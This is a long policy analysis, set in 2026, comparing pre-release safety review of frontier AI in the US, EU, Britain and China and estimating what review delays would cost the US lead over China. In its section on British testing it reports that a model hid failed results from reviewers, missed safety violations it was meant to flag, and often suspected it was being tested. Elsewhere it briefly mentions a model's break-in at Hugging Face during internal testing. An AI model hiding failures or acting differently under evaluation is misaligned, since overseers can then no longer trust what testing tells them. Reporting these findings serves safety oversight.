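CAISI, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has become less independent and less open. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. In April the administration hired and fired one director within days, and the next resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre no longer released its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

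In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to its science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November, two former officials were saying that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office.

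Some people think this could bring CAISI more influence and money. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress its findings. The risk is greater if the people who receive a worrying result are also responsible for keeping the United States ahead. In October Trump gave Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, the job of coordinating federal efforts to maintain American leadership in AI. There is no evidence so far that anyone has changed a test result to protect that leadership.

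CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The speed argument explains this poorly, because understaffed testers take longer, and officials who worried mainly about delay would have good reason to give CAISI more staff. OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in quick releases, has asked policymakers to increase CAISI's funding.

### How the six measures changed

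The table compares American review just before the January 2025 repeal with its state in late 2026.

| Measure | Before the repeal | Late 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No set period | Up to 30 days for covered models, with actual times unpublished | Unclear |
| Scope | Test results due on several dangers, but only for the largest models | NSA process covers cyber abilities, while CAISI also tests for other dangers | Mixed |
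| Access | Agreements with two companies | Agreements with at least five companies | Stronger |
| Independence | Testers inside a standards agency | NSA selects covered models, and CAISI staff work more closely with the White House | Weaker |
| Openness | Some detailed test reports published | CAISI no longer publishes, and the framework is secret | Weaker |
| Power to act | Could require test results but not delay a release | Voluntary on paper, but the government has held back two companies' models | Stronger, on uncertain legal grounds |

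The China argument has clearly reduced only the time allowed for review, and only relative to a draft. Review has also become less independent and less open, but there is little sign that fear of China was the cause. The government's power to act has grown, although applying the speed argument consistently would have kept it small.

The government's greater power over releases doesn't necessarily make up for the loss of openness. A government that can stop a release but doesn't explain its standards may block the wrong model, or allow a dangerous one because its maker has friends in the White House. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned on the day of the signing that officials could "weaponize" their discretion against companies such as Anthropic. Ten days later, the government restricted Anthropic's models, though this doesn't prove that he was right about the motive.

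### State laws and attempts to override them

No federal law requires developers to test frontier models before release, so some states have written their own rules. In 2024, California came close to enacting a strict bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut the models down and eventually hire outside auditors. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out large models whether or not people used them in risky settings.

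A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety policies, report serious incidents to the state and release a safety report with each new frontier model. The report must describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The law makes review more open, but it does not let the state test a model or delay its release.

New York followed a similar path. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to drop that ban and bring the act closer to California's law. The law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee developers.

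A 2026 Illinois bill that OpenAI supported proposed to protect developers from liability for some catastrophic harms if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This would reward openness, but it could also weaken developers' incentive to look for problems beyond what the reports require.

California and New York both considered rules that could have kept a model off the market, but adopted disclosure rules instead. Competition probably contributed, but much of it was with other states for companies and jobs. The bills' opponents also had objections unrelated to competition, including doubts that anyone could define an unreasonable risk in advance.

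The China argument is much more prominent in federal attempts to override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In November Trump called for a single federal standard and warned that China would otherwise "easily catch us". Supporters then tried to add an override to the annual defence bill and failed again.

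In December 2025, Trump turned to an executive order, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. According to Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, the June 2026 order builds on the December order. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration still has to persuade judges or Congress.

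This campaign doesn't depend on China either, because companies would dislike following 50 different sets of rules even without Chinese competitors. Mentioning China also failed to persuade Congress in 2025, when many Republicans joined Democrats in defending the states' right to regulate. The speed argument has had more effect on the president, who can change policy after a phone call, than on Congress, where supporters need a majority.

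### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to lead the new Congress's agenda and expects hearings and subpoenas on it. Those hearings and subpoenas could quickly make American review more open, because a committee can demand documents without the president's signature. It could ask for the August framework, the unpublished CAISI reports and records of how long each test lasted.

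Making review mandatory would be harder because Trump can veto a bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. The Congressional Research Service lists one bill that would require testing before deployment and a draft that includes security tests for frontier models. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to public disclosure and court review. That would give the power used in June a firmer legal basis and make it harder to abuse.

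Congress could also increase CAISI's budget. Trump would have to sign the spending bill, but he might accept more funding for testers as part of a larger agreement, especially if developers keep asking for it.

The speed argument will probably remain influential, but not everyone who uses it opposes regulation. After Trump signed the June order, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said it was now Congress's turn to address catastrophic risk "without ceding ground to China". Someone who holds that view could support mandatory review if it were quick and had enough staff. A bill that sets a firm deadline for the government, as well as obligations for developers, would therefore have a better chance of attracting Republican votes.

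## Review of AI models in Europe, Britain and China

Since President Trump repealed Biden's AI order in January 2025, the European Union has delayed large parts of its AI law, Britain has put off a promised bill and China has added guidance on extreme risks. If American speed were weakening safety review elsewhere, all three should have loosened their review of frontier models in that time. But most of what Europe delayed does not concern frontier models, and rivalry explains some of these decisions much better than others.

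### What the European Union kept and what it delayed

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for uses of AI and for general-purpose models. Its high-risk rules cover uses that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that scores exams or sorts job applications, and AI that assists in robotic surgery.

The rules for general-purpose models apply whatever people use them for. They are strictest for models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. According to the European Commission, developers must tell it when they know they are building such a model, and must assess and reduce the risks. Most of the relevant developers have signed the code of practice that sets out how to do this. Under the code, developers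 send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks before launch and normally bring in outside evaluators, but they don't have to wait for permission to release the model.

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. It can also fine a developer €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and to use these powers only if those discussions fail.

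Three weeks before those powers began, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. The table shows its main effects.

| Rule | Change |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as exam scoring and job applications | Delayed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys | Delayed to August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Four extra months for systems already on sale |
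| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must support it but no longer have to ensure it |
| Sexual images of people without their consent, and child abuse images | New ban on AI systems that make them, from December 2026 |
| Risk duties for the most capable models | No delay |
| AI Office's supervision | Extended to more systems built on general-purpose models |

The law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delays to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up national authorities. Its passages explaining the new dates mention neither the United States nor China. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on its 423 to 57 vote for the changes, gives legal certainty and help for companies as the reasons.

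The standards were indeed late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Without the standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves how to show that they complied. But the delay doesn't explain why the EU also relaxed the duty on staff knowledge, a change it justified by the burden on smaller companies.

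Some observers think rivalry played a larger part in the decision. Chatham House attributes Europe's turn towards competitiveness to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth. According to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, Europe softened its rules partly because it wanted access to the most advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. But the Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, after industry and member states had complained about the pace of the law, according to the law firm Cooley. Anthropic didn't announce Mythos until April 2026, so hope of getting the model might have helped the proposal through Parliament but can't have prompted it. Delaying the rules on exam scoring would also do little for Anthropic while the rules on its models stayed in force.

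Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes to it "more cosmetic than real", despite the talk of protecting Europe's competitiveness. If the EU were racing to deregulate, it would probably have made changes closer to what she wanted.

The French and German lobbying mentioned earlier is the clearest European case of competitiveness weakening the frontier rules. France wanted to protect its own developer, Mistral. The lobbying took place in 2023, more than a year before Trump returned to office, so his deregulation could not have caused it.

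The review may still be weaker in practice than the rules suggest. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An office with too few testers may rely on what developers tell it, and outsiders would struggle to notice because the code lets developers keep most of their risk reports private.

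### How Britain tests models

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Besides the simulated cyberattacks and jailbreaks described earlier, it uses large sets of automated questions and has experts try to get dangerous help from a model. Its "human uplift" studies compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. These studies are slow, but they assess the risk of biological weapons more directly than test questions do, because a model can know a lot of biology and still be of little help to a novice in a laboratory.

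Some of AISI's latest results suggest that testing is getting harder. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. The model also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it checked, and in 51% when it could also see the written reasoning. In 85% of runs, it suspected it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, testers learn less from a good result about how it will behave with ordinary users, and giving them more time doesn't solve this.

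AISI can't compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. The Labour party's 2024 manifesto promised to change this with binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

### Why Britain has put off a law

The government repeatedly delayed the promised bill. Evidence published by UK Parliament describes a delayed consultation and a narrow scope, which the government summed up as "tomorrow's models, not today's". In February 2025 Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Britain said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance. Days later the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Chatham House thinks the government turned from regulation to securing American investment and a business environment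 closer to America's.

Ministers have given several reasons for waiting. Lord Leong told the House of Lords in February 2026 that the government would legislate carefully while keeping Britain "globally competitive", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026). UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a ministerial answer from September, said that existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it. Under that approach, the financial regulator can check how a bank uses a model, but no regulator has to examine the model before its release. In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government still struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

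On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made the most direct argument against a law. He said it would be "counterproductive" if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He added that no one country could solve the problem with its own law.

This differs from the American speed argument because Reynolds worried that foreign companies would leave Britain out, not that Britain would lose a lead. He said that the best models come first from the United States and then from China. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, note that Apple delayed several AI features in the EU, and Meta held back its Llama models, because of the difficulty of complying with European digital rules. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a developer would lose less by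 skipping it.

But Reynolds was answering calls for a law to slow frontier AI down. A law that only required developers to give AISI their models a few weeks before launching them in Britain would be much less of a burden. Most of the leading developers have accepted Europe's code, and many of them already let AISI test their models voluntarily. His argument is therefore much weaker against mandatory testing than against a mandatory slowdown.

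### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He based this on a letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which warned that AI's abilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them, but stressed that this was highly uncertain. AISI is concerned that companies increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI. Its *Technical primer* adds that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure models' abilities, assess risks and test safeguards.

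Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
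- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The principle of independent checks comes closest to pre-release review, but it doesn't specify how long experts would have, what access they would get or whether they could stop a release. AISI was due to publish details of possible international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI and invited companies to let AISI evaluate their models. The latest budget included another £500 million for testing frontier AI, improving cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

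He was responding to a warning about the technology and to a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that investigators suspected was AI-assisted. His announcement named no rival country, but competition may still explain the order of his plans. As Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although many in Parliament want stronger oversight at home. A common standard would remove Reynolds's worry, because a developer would gain nothing by avoiding Britain.

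But waiting for other countries gives them a say over British law. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China to join. If either refuses, Britain could end up with neither a compact nor a law. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham conceded that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

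### What China checks before a launch

Of the three, China has the strictest compulsory check before launch, but it is aimed mainly at political content. Before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public, a company must assess the service's security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company tests the service and submits the results. Officials then test it with their own questions, and the company can launch it once it is on a public register.

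The main technical standard for these assessments, TC260-003, covers training data and the model's answers. Wong and Fedasiuk explain that developers must sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of them contain "illegal and negative" information. Developers must also test the model with at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model has to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a developer cannot pass with a model that refuses almost everything.

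Wong and Fedasiuk conclude that China has so far treated model safety mainly as a matter of the regime's security. Models from DeepSeek, for example, refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 4 June 1989. A model could pass all these numerical tests without anyone measuring whether it can break into a power company's network. The filing rule also applies to services offered to the public in China, so it does little to protect people abroad who download a Chinese model and run it themselves.

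Chinese institutions have begun to address these other dangers. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that the national standards committee has created a special tier for advanced systems, near 10²⁶ training operations. The Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia have a framework that requires tests for extreme risks before a model's release. In September 2026 the government published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which explicitly includes the risk of losing control of AI. The Shanghai framework is a developer's own policy and the government's is a policy document, but officials have announced plans for legislation on the whole life cycle of AI, which could make such tests compulsory.

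### China's answer to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Beijing dismissed the American calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that such talk and "malicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Trump rejected a slowdown too, because he thought it would let China catch up.

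Amodei had combined a proposal for shared caution with a warning about China. A Chinese official could hardly welcome the proposal without seeming to accept the warning, so Guo's reply does not amount to a rejection of all restraint. Trump met Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen in November. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI's security risks and keep it "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". Neither government gave details, so these statements show little more than a willingness to talk.

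### Is safety becoming a field of competition?

Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that Chinese companies have started to take safety more seriously. The change is recent. She cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, in which developers published a safety report for only 3.6%, or about 31 of them. In the weeks before her column, several companies did more:

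- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
- DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before publishing the model in stages.

These improvements in scope, independence and openness count against the belief that Chinese developers will always ignore safety while Americans test. They are weaker evidence that companies now compete on safety, which would require buyers to prefer safer models or companies to publish reports because a competitor had. Such competition could explain several announcements in a few weeks, but the companies could also all have been responding to the planned law, or to alarm abroad about models that had broken into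 outside systems. Thorbecke points to pressure from debates abroad and from Beijing, where the Party has its own reasons to fear machines it can't control. She doubts that the trend will be enough.

The evidence that China competes to write the rules is stronger. According to Wong and Fedasiuk, Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with two international standards bodies in 2025, and China offers poorer countries its rules together with cheap models, data centres and training. If those countries adopt Chinese rules, Chinese models will already comply, while American companies will have to adapt theirs. This resembles the Brussels effect, but many of the rules that would spread are about controlling content. For example, a country could adopt all of TC260-003 and be no better protected against AI-assisted cyberattacks.

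### Comparison with the United States

The table compares review of frontier models in late 2026.

| Measure | United States | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 30 days, voluntary | 20 business days appropriate for most tests under the code | No set period | About six months in one early case |
| Scope | Cyber abilities under the June order, other dangers at CAISI | Systemic risks of the most capable models | Cyber, biology, chemistry, safeguards and behaviour | Mainly political and other banned content |
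| Access | By agreement | Commission can demand it | By agreement | Officials can question the service |
| Independence | Government testers, increasingly close to the White House | Mostly developers, with outside evaluators | Government testers who need developers' goodwill | Developers, then officials who answer to the Party |
| Openness | Framework and recent CAISI reports unpublished | Most risk reports private | AISI publishes some results | Public register without test results |
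| Power to act | Voluntary on paper, but two companies' models held back | Fines and withdrawal, but no approval before launch | None over releases | Can stop a public launch |

China can block the launch of a model, but its review focuses mainly on what people outside China would consider the wrong dangers. Britain has no power to block a launch, though it does look for the dangers that matter most to them. Europe has the best combination of scope and power on paper, but it isn't yet clear how firmly the AI Office will use that power.

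No government officially justified these changes by saying that another country had shortened its own review. Europe's stated reasons for delay were domestic, and it let its frontier rules take effect on time while the United States was relying on voluntary testing. China's content rules serve the Party's control at home and were in force well before Trump returned to office. Britain comes closest to the race to the bottom that some people fear, because its ministers cite competitiveness and foreign developers when they explain the missing law. But the ministers fear that companies will withhold their models from Britain, which could happen even if the United States and China were not racing each other.

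## How much of a national lead a review would cost

The speed argument depends on how far the United States leads China and how much of that lead a review would use up.

### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one index of ability. By that measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

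CAISI (2026) used a similar method to evaluate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the model's chance of success is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)),

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks for an American model of the same ability. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, had more than ten times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task.

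DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months, but DeepSeek had chosen the tests. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that developers could not have trained on.

The gap looked smaller by July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model's overall ability matched that of an American model six months older, and its cyber ability matched that of one four months older. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had reached the top tier "overnight".

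The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, found Kimi K3 less than two months behind the US frontier on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to coding and to tasks that models carry out as agents. On a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index, the gap was about five months. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker than the newest American models in cyber ability.

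| Date | Chinese model | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Best at each time | 7 on average | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 | CAISI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 | DeepSeek's chosen tests |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6, or 4 in cyber | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01, Epoch AI's index |

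All of these figures measure how long ago an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. Another measure of the lead is how long China will take to match today's best American model. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, scaling01 projected 11 months based on the overall Chinese trend and just under nine based on the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese developers.

The length of a lead also depends on the date it is counted from. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview in February, selected partners got it in April, and the public got the comparable Fable 5 in June. Counting from February rather than June makes the lead three and a half months longer. In scaling01's view, Kimi K3 seemed so close to American models partly because American developers were holding back their best ones.

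More recent reports are mostly forecasts. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of American chip controls and a crackdown on copying. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. By contrast, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the performance gap at a record low of about 3% in October, but a percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise. Seven months is a reasonable lead to assume in a calculation, though the true figure could easily be four or nine.

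### What a review of fixed length does

Suppose that an American developer finishes a new model every three months and that a Chinese developer releases an equivalent seven months after each one is finished. Without a review, Americans have each model for seven months before the Chinese equivalent appears. The table shows how many months of this release lead remain if every American model has to wait for a review. A month counts as 30 days.

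| Model | 30 days, work continues | 90 days, work continues | 30 days, work stops | 90 days, work stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Second | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Third | 6 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Fourth | 6 | 4 | 3 | −5 |

If the developer keeps working on its next model during a one-month review, its release lead shrinks once, from seven months to six. The next model also comes out a month late, so it too is released six months ahead. The developer still finishes every model seven months before its Chinese rival matches it.

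If all work stops during each review, the American lead shrinks further with every model. Under a 90-day review, the Chinese equivalent of the third model would come out two months before the American original. People who fear that review will make the United States lose the race often seem to have something like this in mind, but no American proposal for pre-release review has required developers to stop work.

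Even the one-off loss of lead may be shorter than the review. American companies already test their models before release, and scaling01 thinks their more thorough testing could make their lead look a month shorter than it is. A government review that ran alongside these tests would delay release by less than its full length.

A month of progress is also small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 30-day delay equals about 1.2 points of progress and a 90-day delay about 3.5. The 90% range for Kimi K3's preliminary score was more than four points wide.

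A company does lose a month in which customers could have used its newest model. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that China puts more emphasis on getting people to use AI than on building the most advanced system. A late American release could therefore help Chinese companies gain users. But Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's previous flagship, and a customer who chooses it for the price probably won't switch to an American model because it arrived 30 days earlier.

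### When the delay builds up

Most real cases would fall between the two halves of the table, because a developer may need its finished model to build the next one. Let *d* be the length of the review and *f* the share of that time by which the next model slips. After *n* more models, the release lead has fallen by

*d* + *n* × *f* × *d*.

If work continues normally, *f* is 0 and only the first *d* remains. If all work stops, *f* is 1.

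Research is the most important reason *f* might be above zero. Suppose that each new model lets a company's researchers work 20% faster than the one before, and that the rules forbid them to use it until the review ends. During a 30-day review they do work that would have taken 25 days with the new model, so they lose five days per model. With four new models a year, that adds 20 days to the 30-day delay from the review itself, for a total loss of 50 days after a year. For a 90-day review, the total is 150 days after one year and the whole seven months after two.

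Whether a review delays use inside the company therefore matters more than whether it lasts 30 days or 60. If researchers can use the model while officials test it, this loss disappears. But some of the danger comes from use inside the company, as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face during internal testing showed. In November 2026, Anthropic began experimenting with a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. In the example above, that wait would set the company back just over two days per model, or about nine days a year.

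Delayed revenue can also slow the next model, because sales pay for chips and electricity. A company that can borrow or keep selling its current model may not have to cut its research. A smaller company might, particularly if customers switch to a competitor during the wait and stay there. Developers also learn from how people use a model, so releasing it a month later gives them a month less of that information. In both cases *f* is probably small for a large developer, but nobody seems to have measured it.

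### Scott Alexander's estimate

The blogger Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the concrete demands of AI safety campaigners would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. For tests of dangerous abilities, he allows $25 million for a large company, because two nonprofit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, do similar work on budgets he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the testing would be at most about 0.1% of the total.

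People who worked at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested multiplying his figure by ten, which gives 1%. He adds perhaps another 1% for later demands, such as outside audits and a way to check where chips are. America had about ten times as much computing power as China, so after a 2% loss, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

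Alexander considers a tenfold advantage in computing power equivalent to a lead of one to two years. If the lead is proportional to the logarithm of the advantage, a fall from tenfold to 9.8-fold shortens it by about three to six days.

The weakest step in Alexander's estimate is the multiplication by ten. It relies on what a few unnamed people said, and it treats delay as a sum of money. Although a company can hire more testers, it can't pay to shorten a compulsory 30-day wait. The bills Alexander had in mind, including California's SB 53, required testing and disclosure but set no waiting period. His estimate is therefore good evidence that testing is cheap, but it doesn't show how much of a national lead would be lost to a fixed review period.

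Alexander's comparison with chip exports is more useful because it doesn't depend on precise estimates. He cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage in computing power to about twofold. By the same conversion, a fall from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months. Alexander points out that David Sacks, who opposed safety regulation, also worked to loosen controls on chips. Someone concerned mainly with the lead would have had much more reason to worry about chip exports than about safety regulation.

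### If China copies American models

The calculations so far assume that Chinese developers keep to their own timetable whatever American companies do. The AI Futures Project thinks they would slow down too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if American companies built less capable models, Chinese companies would have worse models to learn from and worse methods to steal.

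Chinese companies learn from American models mainly through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a better one. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the methods were becoming more sophisticated.

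How much this matters is uncertain. Chan told the committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese researchers had made real innovations of their own. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's abilities into those it developed at home and those it got from America, for example through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They would rather know how large the gap would be if America slowed down than how large it is today.

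The argument is about slower development, but part of it applies to a release review. Chinese developers can't collect answers from a model before they have access to it. If half of their progress in matching a model depended on such access, a 30-day delay in its release would hold them back by about 15 days, so the American lead would shrink by only about 15 days. A review doesn't delay theft in the same way, because the model is already on the company's computers and could be stolen during the review. If the American crackdown on distillation succeeds, China will fall further behind but will also depend less on when American models come out.

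### Open-ended reviews, queues and military leads

The calculations assume that every review ends on time. Opponents of the June 2026 order feared that a voluntary review would turn into a licence, and government action soon kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days and GPT-5.6 in a limited preview for about two weeks. Either delay would use up less than a tenth of a seven-month lead. But neither company knew how long it would have to wait, and a developer that can't predict its release date may also delay hiring, advertising and contracts. A seven-month hold would eliminate the release lead. These risks are a good reason to limit how long the government can take, though a deadline can also make reviewers careless.

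A more ordinary danger is that models will have to queue for review. Suppose companies release six models in three months, as they did shortly before the May dispute over the order, with one arriving every 15 days. If the government has one team and each review takes 30 days, the second model waits 15 days, the third waits 30 and the sixth waits 75. Including its own review, the sixth model is delayed by 105 days. Unlike the delay from a fixed window, this one keeps growing for as long as models arrive faster than the team can test them. If the models arrived evenly, adding a second team or halving the length of each review would eliminate the queue, though shorter reviews would mean less testing. If all six arrived on the same day, the last two would still wait 60 days with two teams.

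A short lead could also matter in war, though Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could disable China's nuclear weapons, many of which are not connected to networks. In any case, the armed forces don't have to wait for a model to go on public sale, and under the June order the government gets it first.

Cyber defence is a better argument for speed. If Chinese models that anyone can download are four months behind in cyber ability, as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 suggests, American banks and power companies have four months to fix the weaknesses that the newest American model can find. Waiting 90 days for access would leave them about one month, and waiting 30 days would leave them three. This is a strong case for giving defenders access quickly, but a much weaker one for quick public release, because criminals would get the model as well.

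### The calls to slow development

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools to control the pace of automated AI development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further, writing that the leading developers "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in Global Times, *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks*, 2026). Elon Musk agreed within hours, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps.

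The AI companies' calls for restraint drew quick replies. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said America would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium and that companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted developers to be accountable but also thought it important to stay ahead. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, noted that the companies calling for restraint were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares. Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* also says that competing incentives in the industry could make a slowdown unlikely.

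Experts at the think tanks were less categorical than the politicians. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) does not rule out that the two leaders will do so, since fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for their meeting. In his April testimony, Chan said that America would have a decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and the race to AGI, which suggests that it has room for some caution. But he also said that America must keep its edge in performance. In Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), Chan and his colleague Elham Tabassi also raise the question of whether fear of catastrophe distracts people from more immediate dangers.

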